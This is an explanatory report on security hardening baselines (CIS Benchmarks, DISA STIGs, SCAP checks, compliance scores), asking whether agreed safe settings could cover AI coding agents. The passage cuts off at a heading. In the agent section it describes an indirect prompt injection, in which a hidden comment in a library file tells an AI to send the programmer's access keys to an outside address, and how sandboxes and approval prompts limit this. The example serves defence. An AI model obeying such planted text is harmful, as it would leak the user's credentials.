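# Community hardening baselines as a standard for safe AI agent deployment

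## What a configuration baseline is and what an AI agent is

A hardening baseline is a published list of recommended security settings for a specific product, such as an operating system, a database or a web browser. Practitioners from many organisations write a community baseline together and agree on its settings. System administrators use baselines to configure their machines, and auditors check the machines against them.

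An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. It can edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages. Agents also have settings, and somebody has to decide which files an agent may change, which websites it may contact and when it must stop and wait for a person.

### Settings, defaults and rules

A setting is a choice that a product leaves to whoever installs or runs it, and the default is the value that applies if nobody chooses. For example, many servers, which are computers that people reach over a network, accept remote logins through a program named OpenSSH. Its configuration file includes the setting `PermitRootLogin`. Root is the administrator account, which can read, change or delete almost anything on the machine.

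OpenBSD's *sshd_config* manual page lists four values for the setting. With `yes`, root can log in remotely like any other user. With `prohibit-password`, root cannot use a password and in practice needs a cryptographic key. With `forced-commands-only`, root can log in with a key, but only to run a command specified beforehand. With `no`, root cannot log in remotely. The default is `prohibit-password`, so unless someone changes it, OpenSSH accepts a remote root login from anyone who holds a valid key.

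Makers may ship IT products with restrictive settings switched off so that the products work for as many users as possible, according to *National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many products may therefore be open to attack as delivered. Hardening means changing a system's settings to give attackers fewer openings.

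The best-known community baselines are the CIS Benchmarks, which the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes. One of them has an entry on root logins, which the security company Tenable reproduces as *5.2.20 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled*. The entry gives the default, the required value (`no`), a reason and the line to add to the configuration file. The reason is that administrators must then log in under their own names before they take on root's powers, which leaves a clear audit trail. *Disable SSH Root Login*, a version of the entry from the monitoring company Datadog, adds that the change reduces direct attacks on root's password. This second reason matters little under the current default, which already refuses passwords for root, so `no` mainly adds accountability. If five administrators all log in as root, the record of what root did may not show which of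 them did it.

An entry in a configuration baseline is a rule that names a setting, its required value, the reason for it and a way to check it. The core parts of a CIS rule are a description, a rationale, the impact, an audit procedure and the steps for making the change. The impact part matters because stricter values usually have drawbacks. For example, a CIS rule for Windows 11 sets the minimum password length at 14 characters, and its impact statement warns that requiring very long passwords can make security worse because people write them down, or mistype them and lock themselves out.

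Organisations differ in how much of that burden they can bear, so a baseline usually comes with profiles, which are named subsets of its rules for a given level of risk or type of use. According to CIS, the Level 1 profile in most CIS Benchmarks contains rules that an organisation can apply fairly quickly while keeping its machines usable. The Level 2 profile is for places where security is the top priority, and applying its rules carelessly can do harm.

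Even within the right profile, a rule may not fit. For example, a company might run a nightly backup that has to log in as root, which the OpenBSD manual mentions as a use for `forced-commands-only`. The company can then record an exception, meaning a decision not to apply the rule, with a reason and an owner. Quinn and Heiserman advise organisations to document every such deviation and its impact, and to accept the risk explicitly. Drift, by contrast, is the gradual departure of a system from the settings it was given. An administrator who sets `PermitRootLogin yes` for an emergency repair and forgets to change it back has caused drift. Exceptions and drift can look much alike on the server, and only the written record distinguishes them.

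### Baselines, frameworks, standards and benchmarks

In this field, it is more useful to look at what a document specifies, and for whom, than at what it is called. Quinn and Heiserman list "lockdown guide", "hardening guide", "security guide" and "benchmark" as other names for what they call a security configuration checklist, and writers on AI use some of the same words for quite different things.

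A baseline specifies values for settings, such as `PermitRootLogin no`. Two auditors who examine the same server should therefore agree on whether that setting is in force.

A control framework states security goals or practices and leaves the values open. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is an example, and Quinn and Heiserman trace the path from one of its goals down to a single machine:

- The framework's outcome PR.AA-01 concerns the management of identities and credentials.
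- NIST maps this outcome to more specific controls in a separate catalogue, among them controls on managing accounts and on identifying users.
- Those controls map in turn to identifiers for individual settings in individual products.
- A script or scanner uses the identifier to report whether the setting has the right value.

An administrator learns what to type into a file only near the end of this path. An organisation can adopt a framework in good faith and still leave remote root logins open, because the framework's goals do not mention OpenSSH. CIS publishes both types of document. It describes its CIS Controls as "a recommended set of actions for cyber defense", while its CIS Benchmarks give the values for particular products. The same distinction applies to new documents about agents. *Agent Baseline*, by Familusi, Manning and colleagues, sets out six security outcomes for organisations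 that use agents, such as discovering which agents are running and constraining what they can do. Despite its title, it is closer to a control framework than to a baseline, because it lists outcomes.

A product standard binds the maker once a law or contract gives it force. For example, it may require that home routers leave the factory without a shared default password. A baseline is written mostly for the people who run a product after delivery. If the maker ships the baseline's values as defaults, the customer has nothing to change.

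In AI research, a benchmark is normally a fixed set of tasks for measuring ability, with a method of scoring, such as the share of a set of programming problems that a model solves. A buyer can learn something from a high score about what an agent can do, but not about what it is allowed to do on the buyer's network, which a baseline covers. The CIS Benchmarks are baselines, despite their name.

### The parts of an agent

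NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software that equips the model with ...". When configuring an agent, it helps to separate five parts.

**The model** takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it cannot change a file or send an email.

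**The harness** is the software and configuration around the model. It supplies instructions, offers tools, carries out the actions the model selects and passes the results back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent in which Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, reserves the word "agent" for the model-driven decision-making loop and treats the harness as the scaffold around it. NIST's wider usage suits this report better, because most of what a person can configure is in the harness.

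**Tools** are the functions the model uses to interact with anything outside itself. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something, for example by writing a file or running a command. Some tools come with the harness and others come from third parties, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. For example, a company can let an agent query its customer database by connecting an MCP server, a small program that offers the query as a tool alongside the built-in ones.

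**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and login sessions that other systems accept as proof of identity. Familusi and colleagues, who work for three companies that sell software and security tools, write that most agents today have no identity of their own. An agent logs in with a user's credentials and inherits that user's permissions, and other systems record its actions as the user's. As with a shared root account, the log may not show who acted.

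**The environment** is where the agent acts, such as a programmer's laptop, a web browser or a rented machine in a data centre. The main risks depend on the environment. Kim and colleagues point to unauthorised code execution for coding agents, while agents that browse the web have to process pages that anyone could have written.

Developers and deployers both make choices about these parts. The developer builds the model or the agent product and picks the defaults. The deployer configures the product and puts it to use. One company can do both, and an individual who installs an agent on a laptop is also a deployer.

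### One task, step by step

Suppose that a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a set of failing tests. Anthropic uses this example and lists six steps that its agent might take:

1. Run the tests to see which of them fail.
2. Read the error messages.
3. Search for the relevant source files.
4. Read those files.
5. Edit the files.
6. Run the tests again.

The model chooses each step based on the previous result, and the harness carries it out. No programmer wrote this sequence in advance.

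How often the agent stops for approval depends on a setting called the permission mode. In manual mode, Claude Code asks a person for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. The programmer would normally see this approval prompt at steps 1, 5 and 6. In "accept edits" mode, step 5 goes ahead without a prompt, but the test commands still need approval. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Auto mode is the default in current versions when a person works with the agent in a terminal. The programmer can also add narrower permission rules, such as one that always lets the test command run. Anthropic specifies that the harness applies rules that deny an action first, then rules that ask about it, then rules that allow it.

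If one of the files at step 4 came from an outside library, somebody could have hidden a comment in it telling any AI system to send the programmer's access keys to a certain web address. This is prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Kim and colleagues call this form indirect, as opposed to direct injection, in which the attacker can write into the user's own request. Familusi and colleagues explain that the attack is possible because a model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions of the person it works for from instructions embedded in the content it processes.

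Whether the attack does any damage depends partly on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide for the coding agent Codex, separates the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask for approval. On a programmer's own computer, the operating system by default blocks network access and lets Codex make changes only in the project folder. A command to send the keys away would then either fail or trigger an approval prompt. If it triggered a prompt, the outcome would depend on how carefully the programmer read it.

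Egress is traffic that leaves the agent's environment. A deployer who has to give the agent network access can limit egress to named destinations. In Codex, an entry that denies a destination always overrides one that allows it.

A rule that fixed only Codex's approval policy would not distinguish between two very different configurations. Both set the policy to `never`, so Codex does not ask for approval. One uses a read-only sandbox, so Codex can only read files. The other uses the sandbox mode that OpenAI names `danger-full-access`, so no sandbox restricts Codex's access to files or the network.

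Written instructions differ from settings. Programmers often keep a file of standing instructions for an agent, such as "do not touch the billing code". Claude Code passes this file to the model as part of the conversation, and the model may or may not follow it. With `PermitRootLogin no`, OpenSSH itself refuses root logins. The operating system likewise enforces a sandbox, whatever the model produces. Auto mode falls in between, because an auditor can confirm that it is on, but what happens to a particular command depends on the classifier's judgement.

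Deployers can also restrict which settings their employees can choose. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI, which both develops and deploys Codex, does this internally. The company's configuration includes the line `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]`, which excludes full access. Like the OpenSSH rule, this is a named setting with a required value in a file that somebody can inspect. Agent configurations can also drift. Familusi and colleagues warn that when a boundary slows down everyday work, users remove it "one 'always allow' at a time".

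Quinn and Heiserman already include AI systems among the products that configuration checklists can cover. Practitioners agreed on safe defaults for servers, and buyers and auditors came to rely on them. Could practitioners do the same for AI agents?

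## How consensus baselines are written

Some of the earliest baselines came from a US National Security Agency (NSA) team that advised defence and other federal agencies on securing their networks. In the mid-1990s, requests for help began to exceed the team's capacity. Trent Pitsenbarger of the NSA recalled in IATAC's *IAnewsletter* (2002), a Defense Department newsletter on information security, that the team started writing guides for administrators it could not advise directly. The first guides appeared in 1997 and covered Windows NT, Microsoft Exchange and Lotus Notes. By autumn 2002 the NSA had 34 guides on its public website, and visitors had downloaded them more than two million times.

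The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets security configurations for the US military's computers. The Defense Department had general security policies, but administrators needed to know which settings would satisfy them. To tell them, DISA created Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs). Each STIG is a baseline for one product, and each of its rules can be traced to a policy requirement. DISA has worked on these guides since 1998, according to *DISA unveils Cyber.mil as new home of cybersecurity standards* (Johnson, 2019).

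Companies had no such agency to write guides for them. In August 2000, a small group of business and government leaders met at the Cosmos Club in Washington to discuss a series of cyberattacks. CIS grew out of that meeting and others. CIS's *Celebrating 20 Years of Cybersecurity* (2020) dates both its incorporation and its first Benchmark, for the Solaris operating system, to 2000. Tony Sager, who led the NSA groups that wrote the guides and later joined CIS, describes the founders' principles in CIS's *20 Years of Creating Confidence in the Connected World*. They wanted to cooperate with industry while staying independent of any vendor's interest, and to improve everyday practice rather than seek perfection.

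### Rival guides for Windows

By 2002 an administrator securing Windows 2000 could choose among guides from several authorities. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Clint Kreitner, the head of CIS, wrote in the same newsletter that the guides all "conflicted in small ways". Organisations that consulted more than one could not proceed with confidence. If, for example, one guide requires passwords of eight characters and another requires twelve, a company that follows the first will fail an audit against the second.

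AP's *Government devises computer security standards to fight most common Internet threats* (2002) describes how experts at CIS, the NSA and NIST, who had three candidate baselines, settled their differences. They met at NIST's offices in Maryland on 18 April 2002, where, according to Paller, "they were told they could leave as soon as they came to an agreement". By that night they had a document of several hundred pages. The three organisations announced the result on 17 July together with DISA, SANS, the General Services Administration (which buys for the federal government) and the FBI's infrastructure protection centre. John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer, said he would not have believed it possible a year earlier. In Route Fifty's *Public-private team agrees on Windows security benchmark* (2002) he called it "a post-Sept. 11 phenomenon".

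Accounts of Microsoft's role differ slightly. Route Fifty lists the company among the organisations that cooperated on the baseline, while AP reported that it reviewed the settings and made suggestions. NIST, which by its own account led the work, credits Microsoft with "valuable technical commentary and advice". Microsoft therefore seems to have advised, while the agencies and non-profits chose the settings. Gilligan wanted to use the baseline in negotiations, and told AP that the Air Force could now present Microsoft and other suppliers with "our common set of expectations".

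Sager and his NSA colleague Brian Henderson wrote in IATAC's newsletter that the new baseline was "essentially identical" in content to the NSA's earlier guides. The difference was the number of organisations that stood behind one document. In their experience, qualified groups that work separately on the same product usually reach very similar conclusions, because they all study the same known vulnerabilities and a product offers only so many settings that can block them. Sager and Henderson were promoting their own project, but the April meeting reached agreement in a day, which supports their explanation. Their explanation also suggests that consensus would be harder to reach when experts do not yet agree on how attacks work or when the product has few settings that stop them.

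### From draft to publication

CIS now runs the process on a website, CIS WorkBench, which anyone can join free of charge. There is a separate community for each product or family of products. CIS describes the typical process in six steps:

1. **Scope.** Subject-matter experts and a lead from CIS define what the Benchmark will cover.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write rules and test them.
3. **Open call.** CIS announces the draft and invites people to join the community, try out the rules and comment.
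4. **Discussion.** Participants raise problems in tickets and discussion threads. The CIS lead and the experts review the comments and adjust the draft, sometimes over several rounds.
5. **Final review.** CIS makes a last call for comments, which lasts about two weeks.
6. **Publication.** The lead and the experts deal with the remaining comments, and CIS publishes the Benchmark as a free PDF. Paying members also get formats that software can read.

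Users can keep commenting after a benchmark is published, and CIS can include corrections in the next release. For example, *Update Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Benchmark Section 1.6.2* (2026), which a user posted on CIS's feedback site in May, states that a published rule on encryption settings is wrong. New product versions also require revisions, and CIS commits to covering each new version of Windows within 90 days.

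More than 12,000 people across all the communities draft rules, edit the text or test the rules on equipment they have access to. CIS's *Now Enlisting IT Experts* invites volunteers who can spare as little as an hour a week. Far fewer people do most of the work on any one document. In its Benchmark for the Debian Linux 12 operating system, which runs to more than 1,000 pages, CIS (2024) gives special thanks to 16 contributors and five editors. It names an employer for only one of them, a contributor from IBM, so readers cannot tell from the list how many of the 21 work for companies with a commercial interest in the rules.

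Vendors may do almost anything other participants may. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, says its engineers participate actively in the Benchmarks for its system. According to CIS's *Contributing to Benchmark Development* (2023), an organisation can even offer to help create a Benchmark for a product it is developing. Yet CIS contrasts its "independent security guidance" with "vendor-driven benchmarks". The contrast is fair only if the CIS lead and the other experts are willing and able to overrule a vendor's engineers.

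CIS does not describe a vote at any stage. The lead and the experts weigh the comments and decide what to change, and discussion continues until they consider the matter settled. "Consensus" here means that they have dealt with every comment, which is a weaker standard than unanimity. Without a vote, a company cannot get its way by signing up fifty employees. But the outcome depends heavily on the judgement of a few people, and CIS sets no threshold that an outsider could use to check whether they reached consensus.

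Participants who lose an argument over a setting can raise it again after publication. CIS advises anyone who disagrees with a published setting to open a ticket or start a discussion, and if the reviewers find the point applicable, they change the rule in the next release. Meanwhile, an organisation that uses the Benchmark voluntarily can record an exception. These options make an informal procedure tolerable, because losing an argument does little harm. Losing becomes more harmful when a regulator or a customer insists on the Benchmark, and a vendor then has more reason to fight over individual rules.

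### The rule against root logins

The `PermitRootLogin` rule is a good example of what the process produces. The table summarises a recent version from Tenable's *5.1.22 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled*, except for the audit step, which comes from an older copy, *5.2.7 Ensure SSH root login is disabled*. `sshd` is the OpenSSH program that accepts logins on the server.

| Part of the rule | Content |
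|---|---|
| Description | The setting determines whether root can log in over SSH |
| Rationale | Individual logins leave a clear audit trail |
| Audit | Ask `sshd` for the value in force and check that the answer is `permitrootlogin no`; then check the configuration file |
| Remediation | Add `PermitRootLogin no` to the configuration file, above any `Include` or `Match` entries |
| Default value | `prohibit-password` |
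| Impact | None given |

The audit step has improved over time. O'Reilly's *Ensuring SSH root login is disabled*, a book excerpt, quotes a version that searches the configuration file for a line beginning with `PermitRootLogin`. The command prints the line whatever its value, so a person has to read the result. Searching the file can also mislead, because OpenSSH uses the first value it finds. If line 10 contains `PermitRootLogin yes` and line 50 contains `PermitRootLogin no`, a hurried auditor may see the second and pass a server that allows root login. The newer audit step avoids this by having `sshd` report the value it would apply to root. The remediation step specifies where in the file the line has to go, also because OpenSSH uses the first value.

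CIS marks this rule "Automated", which means a program can check whether a machine passes. It marks other rules "Manual" because the right answer depends on the site. For example, the Debian Benchmark has a manual rule that only approved services should accept connections from the network, and CIS cannot know which services a particular company has approved.

The rule's text also shows the limits of open review. Its rationale in Tenable's copy is that barring root logins "limits opportunity for non-repudiation", but the rule is meant to increase non-repudiation, which means that people cannot plausibly deny what they did. The same error appears in an older version, Tenable's *6.2.8 Disable SSH Root Login*, so the sentence was evidently copied from one Benchmark to the next. Reviewers did fix a different mistake. Tenable's *5.3.11 Ensure SSH root login is disabled* gives the default as `no`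 in the description and as `without-password`, an older name for `prohibit-password`, further down. The recent version has only the correct default. Neither mistake affected the required value, which is what administrators apply.

The missing impact statement matters more, because the rule can lock administrators out. Red Hat has a support article for customers who could no longer log in as root over SSH after applying the CIS settings. The cloud software project OpenStack, which implemented DISA's version of the rule, warned in *V-72247* that before applying it, administrators should make sure there is an ordinary user account from which they can obtain root's powers. CIS's general advice in the Debian Benchmark is to try changes on test machines, then on a small group of users, and only then more widely.

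### Levels of strictness

Experts who agree that a setting improves security may still disagree about whether it is worth the inconvenience. Profiles let them publish a strict rule without recommending it to everyone.

The distinction between Level 1 and Level 2 goes back to the Windows work of 2002. In *CIS Windows NT/2000 Benchmarks*, Smith described Level I as the minimum recommended configuration and Level II as the baseline the government agencies had agreed on. At the launch, Kreitner conceded in eWeek's *U.S. Consensus Standards Likely Enforced* that the agreed baseline went beyond CIS's own Level I requirements and that users might "possibly experience interference with applications".

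In current Benchmarks, Level 2 contains every Level 1 rule and adds stricter ones. Two neighbouring rules in the Debian Benchmark show how the authors draw the line:

- A Level 1 rule locks an account after at most five wrong passwords in a row. This makes it harder to break in by guessing.
- A Level 2 rule extends the lock to root. This protects the most powerful account, but someone who keeps entering wrong passwords can then shut administrators out of it. The impact statement warns that attackers could exploit the lock to deny access to legitimate users if it never expires.

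Both rules have the same rationale, so their levels differ because of the drawbacks of applying them. The Debian Benchmark also has separate profiles for servers and workstations, making four in all.

Some Benchmarks have a third type of profile, the STIG profile, which replaced an earlier Level 3. *Security Via Consensus* (LaVada, 2024) explains that the STIG profile contains the recommendations specific to DISA's guides and shows where they overlap with Levels 1 and 2. A company that sells to the US military can then work from one document instead of comparing two.

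### Baselines from governments and vendors

There are three ways to write baselines. CIS writes them by community consensus, government agencies such as DISA issue them on their own authority, and vendors write them for their own products.

DISA writes some STIGs itself, some with other government bodies such as the NSA, and some from vendors' drafts. DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025) describes how it works with vendors. If DISA decides that the military needs a STIG for a product, it gives the vendor a template of general requirements for that type of product. The vendor completes ten of the requirements as a trial within two weeks and then has 90 days to submit a full draft. For each requirement, the vendor must state whether the product always complies, customers can configure it to comply, it cannot comply, or the requirement does not apply. DISA can reject the draft, and it tests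 the instructions on the product before publication.

The resulting rules can look much like CIS's. DISA's STIG for SUSE Linux, which Tenable reproduces, also requires `PermitRootLogin no` for accountability. DISA adds a severity rating to each rule, which helps administrators who cannot fix everything at once. STIG Viewer's *Ubuntu 24.04 LTS must prevent direct login to the root account* (2026), for example, is rated medium.

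Microsoft publishes its own security baselines for Windows. In *Security configuration guidance support*, it welcomes outside efforts but "highly" recommends its own guides to customers who need more than the default settings. It refers questions about other guides to the organisations that issued them, so a customer whose application stops working after they apply a CIS rule may have to seek help from CIS.

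A vendor has the advantage in speed, because it knows what is in a new version before anyone else and can prepare a baseline for launch day. DISA can be just as quick when it works with the vendor early. DVIDS's *DISA Team Develops New STIG Process* (2013) reports that DISA had a STIG for Samsung's Knox phone software before the product went on sale.

Without such early work, both DISA and CIS can take months to publish a baseline after a product's release. Red Hat released Enterprise Linux 10 in May 2025. The CIS Benchmark had reached version 1.0.1 by mid-October, when Tenable's *CIS Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 Benchmark v1.0.1* (2025) listed checks for it as in development. DISA's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), which has 434 rules, came out on 26 February 2026. CIS was faster for this product but may not be in general. Some products never get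 a baseline. DISA chooses products mainly by how widely the military uses them, Johnson reports, and CIS needs enough volunteers who know the product.

Independence is the vendor's weak point. A company has little incentive to publish a list of its own unsafe defaults, or to tell customers to switch off features it wants them to use. Paller and Kreitner complained in 2002 that vendors' installation programs turned on services that users did not need and often did not know about. DISA has no product to sell, but it writes for military networks, and a small business may find its rules too strict. CIS writes for a broader public. It sells memberships and tools built around the Benchmarks, so it gains when more organisations use them, but it has no obvious reason to favour one vendor's product over another.

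The vendor's engineers know best what each setting does, so both CIS and DISA involve them. CIS also draws on people who run the product alongside other companies' software and see what breaks, but it warns in the Debian Benchmark that its communities cannot test for conflicts with every possible system. DISA relies more on evidence from the vendor. A vendor that reports that its product cannot meet a requirement has to name the missing feature and describe the remaining risk. A vendor that claims its product always complies has to supply proof, such as a test report or a published manual. DISA does not accept blog posts or emails as proof.

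## How a written rule becomes an automated check

DISA's guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 has 434 rules. An organisation with 500 such servers would need 217,000 checks to examine them all once, far too many to do by hand. A program can do the checks, but somebody first has to translate each rule into instructions the program can follow. If each scanner maker did its own translation, two scanners could test the same rule differently.

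The Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) avoids this duplication with a set of shared formats. A baseline's publisher writes the rules and their tests once, and any scanner that supports SCAP can run them. *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version, 1.4, which combines 12 specifications.

Automated checks rely mainly on two formats. The Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) holds the checklist, including the rule text, the profiles and, after a scan, the results. The Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language (OVAL) is used to write the tests, which specify where to look on a machine and what should be there.

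SCAP also uses shared identifiers, so that tools from different makers use the same names for what they test. A Common Configuration Enumeration (CCE) number identifies one setting in one product. For example, CCE-3867-0 refers to a Windows setting for recording account logons. Another scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), gives each product and version a standard name.

For rules that a program cannot check on its own, SCAP has a questionnaire language that collects answers from people. Prisaca and colleagues advise authors not to use it where OVAL can do the same check correctly.

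### The root-login rule as a test

In SCAP, the rule against remote root logins could go through these steps:

1. The author writes the rule in XCCDF with a title, a description and the CCE number for the setting. The test itself is in a separate OVAL section, and the rule refers to it by name.
2. In OVAL, the author specifies what to examine (the `PermitRootLogin` line in OpenSSH's configuration file) and the value to expect (`no`).
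3. An administrator chooses a profile and starts the scan. The scanner uses CPE names to work out whether the checklist applies to the machine.
4. The scanner reads the file and compares the value it finds with the expected one.
5. The scanner converts the OVAL result into an XCCDF result. It adds this to a report that also gives the rule's severity and weight, the start and end times of the scan, the machine's address and the account the scanner used.

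The conversion in step 5 follows a fixed scheme:

| Situation on the server | OVAL result | XCCDF result |
|---|---|---|
| The value is `no` | true | pass |
| The value is `yes` or `prohibit-password` | false | fail |
| The test does not apply to this machine | not applicable | notapplicable |
| The scanner cannot read the file | error | error |

Translating a written rule into a test can introduce mistakes. For example, a test that accepts any line reading `PermitRootLogin no` would wrongly pass a server on which an earlier line, which takes precedence, sets the value to `yes`. NIST has a tool that validates the format of SCAP files, but Quinn and Heiserman warn that it does not detect errors of logic, such as a test that uses "equal to" where it should use "equal to or greater than". If the rule requires passwords of at least 14 characters, such a test would fail a company that requires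 16.

### The National Checklist Program

NIST runs a public catalogue of baselines, the National Checklist Program, which it created in 2003, according to MeriTalk's *NIST releases fresh draft for security checklist users developers*. Anyone who develops a baseline can submit it. NIST screens the submission for completeness and accuracy, opens it to public comment for 30 days and then lists it. The developer tests the baseline and does not have to send NIST the test data. A listed baseline has therefore been screened and publicly reviewed, but NIST has not necessarily tested the settings itself.

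NIST's *Checklist Repository* has 911 entries, the latest dated 5 August 2026. One entry, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is for Gemini, the AI assistant in Google's office software.

Of the 20 newest entries in the catalogue, only one offers complete SCAP content. Four offer XCCDF alone, ten offer some other machine-readable format and five offer only prose. Four of those five are CIS Benchmarks, which appear only as prose because CIS reserves its SCAP files for members. The programme is more than 20 years old, but an administrator who picks a baseline from the catalogue may still have to find or write the automated tests.

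### What a compliance score counts

Scanners usually sum up a machine's results in a percentage. Suppose that a baseline has 200 rules and that a server passes 170, fails 20 and has 10 that do not apply. The unweighted score leaves out the last group:

170 / (170 + 20) = 170 / 190 = 89.5%

If those ten rules had instead ended in errors and the scanner counted errors as failures, the score would be 170/200, or 85%.

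A second server could also score 89.5% while failing 20 completely different rules. One of the two might allow root to log in with a password, while the other only lacks the right warning text on its login screen. Both failures lower the score by the same amount.

Weights are meant to correct this. A simple weighted score divides the total weight of the rules a machine passed by the total weight of the rules that applied. If five critical rules, including the one on root logins, have a weight of 10 each and the other 185 have a weight of 1, the total weight is 235.

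| Server | Rules failed | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 critical, 15 others | 89.5% | 72.3% |
| B | 20 others | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| C | 1 critical | 99.5% | 95.7% |

The weights give A and B different scores. C scores best on both measures, but it may be easier to break into than B if its one failure is an open root login. An administrator needs the list of failed rules to see that.

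Weighting also makes scores harder to interpret. A user of the open-source scanner OpenSCAP reported that the figures for one server did not add up. On that server, 112 rules passed, 103 failed and 10 had other results, so the unweighted score would be 112/215, or 52.1%, excluding the ten. Preisler (2017) replied in *OpenSCAP Evaluation Report summary* that by default the scanner reports a weighted average, in which more severe rules count for more. *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* (Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) defines more than one scoring model, so two scanners can follow the specification, obtain the same results for every rule and still report different percentages.

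Exceptions change the score too. Suppose that the company in the first example has approved exceptions for 5 of its 20 failures. It could handle them in three ways:

- It keeps the exceptions in a separate record and leaves the results as failures. The score stays at 170/190, or 89.5%.
- It removes the five rules from its own version of the profile. The score rises to 170/185, or 91.9%.
- It overrides the five results and counts them as passes, and the score becomes 175/190, or 92.1%.

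The server's settings are the same in all three cases. If the company removed all 20 failed rules, the score would be 100%. Anyone comparing two companies' scores therefore needs to know which rules each left out and why. Quinn and Heiserman recommend that monitoring account for known and approved deviations instead of producing "a flat list of pass/fail items".

### Why fixing lagged behind checking

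A scan identifies the rules a machine fails, but somebody still has to change the settings. Stöckle, Grobauer and Pretschner (2020), in *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides*, point out that SCAP specifies automated checking in great detail but not automated fixing. XCCDF has had a field for fixes since at least 2011, but publishers almost always supplied only instructions for people to read. The main exception was the OpenSCAP project, whose Linux baselines included fix scripts for many rules.

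Checking a setting is safer to automate than changing it, because a scanner only reads the setting. A faulty check normally produces a wrong report, whereas a faulty fix can stop an application or lock administrators out. Like CIS, Quinn and Heiserman therefore advise organisations to introduce changes in stages, and they also recommend making a backup first.

Fixes are also harder to share, because organisations use different tools to change settings and each tool needs its own version of the fix. Nearly every organisation alters a public baseline before applying it, and then has to repeat those changes in every version.

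Stöckle and colleagues tried to produce the fixes automatically from the written rules. They started with DISA's baseline for Windows Server 2016, which has 274 rules, 207 of them with automated checks. Their program used eleven sentence patterns to find the setting's name and required value in each rule's instructions. It then checked that the setting existed and could take that value, mostly by consulting the files in which Microsoft defines Windows settings.

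The program handled 173 rules without manual effort. The researchers corrected or added another 27 by hand, which brought the total to 200. They report these results as 83% and 96% of the rules, counting only the 207 with automated checks. The corresponding shares of the whole baseline are 63% and 73%.

The researchers then applied 12 CIS Benchmarks for Windows, Microsoft Office and two browsers to newly installed systems. Of the 2,014 rules with automated checks, the systems passed 357 (17.7%) before the changes and 1,965 (97.6%) afterwards. CIS's own scanner checked the systems, so the results did not depend on the researchers' own assessment. These results measure compliance with the Benchmarks, but not how well the systems resist attack or how useful they are to the people who work on them.

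Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in the Benchmarks. For one Microsoft Word rule, the automated check expected a different value than the written instructions produce, so an administrator who followed the instructions would fail the check. Another problem came from Microsoft, which had misspelled "retrieve" in a definition file, so the program could not validate the correctly spelled value in the Benchmark.

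The method worked well partly because DISA and CIS write their Windows rules in formulaic sentences and Microsoft publishes most of the valid settings in machine-readable files. The researchers found no comparable files for Android and were unsure whether they could reach such high percentages on Linux.

### One source for the fix and the check

The Word example shows what can go wrong when people write the instructions and the check separately. The engineering company Siemens dealt with this by generating both from one source. *Hardening with Scapolite* (Stöckle, Grobauer and colleagues, 2022) describes the text format the company uses. In one rule, on passwords for removable drives, the rule's author specifies that the fix should set a minimum length of 15 characters and that the check should accept 15 or more. Software then generates one script to change the setting and another to check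 it.

Siemens tests the scripts on temporary virtual machines in the following order:

1. Check the unchanged machine.
2. Apply the rules.
3. Check it again.
4. Undo the changes.
5. Check that the old settings are back.

The second check can include a comparison with another scanner. In a test of the Level 1 profile for Windows 10, the company's scripts found 75 compliant rules and 272 non-compliant ones on the unchanged machine, then successfully applied 336 rules. CIS's scanner still failed some rules that the company's scripts had passed. In one case, the written rule required administrators to disable a setting, but the scanner passed the machine only if the setting was left unconfigured.

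A large company has to repeat this cycle many times. With three security levels and separate profiles for servers and ordinary users' machines, one version of an operating system needs six test runs. Siemens's scheme for its office IT allows up to 27 levels in theory. The testers also had to exclude a few rules that would have cut their connection to the test machine.

Stöckle and colleagues, some of whom work for Siemens, conclude that the company now finds most problems before it releases a baseline. They base this on experience and give no error counts from before and after the change. The discrepancies they document are better evidence, because they show that even an established scanner can deviate from the written rule it is supposed to test.

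### What a pass proves

A pass on the root-login rule means that the scanner's test found the required value on that machine at the time of the scan. If the scan ended at 10:07 and an administrator changed the setting at 10:08, the report is still correct for the time of the scan, but it no longer matches the server's current setting.

Even at 10:07, the server may not have been enforcing the value in the file. OpenSSH reads its configuration only when it starts or when someone tells it to reload. If an administrator changes `yes` to `no` but does not reload OpenSSH, a test that reads the file will pass while the server still accepts root logins. A pass also does not show whether anyone logged in as root last week, when the old value was in force.

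Prisaca and colleagues recommend that scanners sign their reports digitally, so that recipients can detect whether a report was later altered. A signature cannot reveal a faulty test or a setting that has changed since the scan. More frequent scans help catch changed settings sooner, and Quinn and Heiserman encourage organisations to check settings in near real time where they can. With a nightly scan, a wrong setting can go unnoticed for almost a day, and if someone corrects it before the next scan, both reports will show a pass.

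## How voluntary baselines became requirements

In 2002, seven organisations agreed on secure settings for Windows 2000, but most owners of Windows computers were free to ignore them. By 2008, US federal agencies had to apply a baseline to their Windows desktops and laptops and consider such baselines when buying software. The change began with one large customer that wanted to spend less on maintenance.

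### The Air Force's standard desktop

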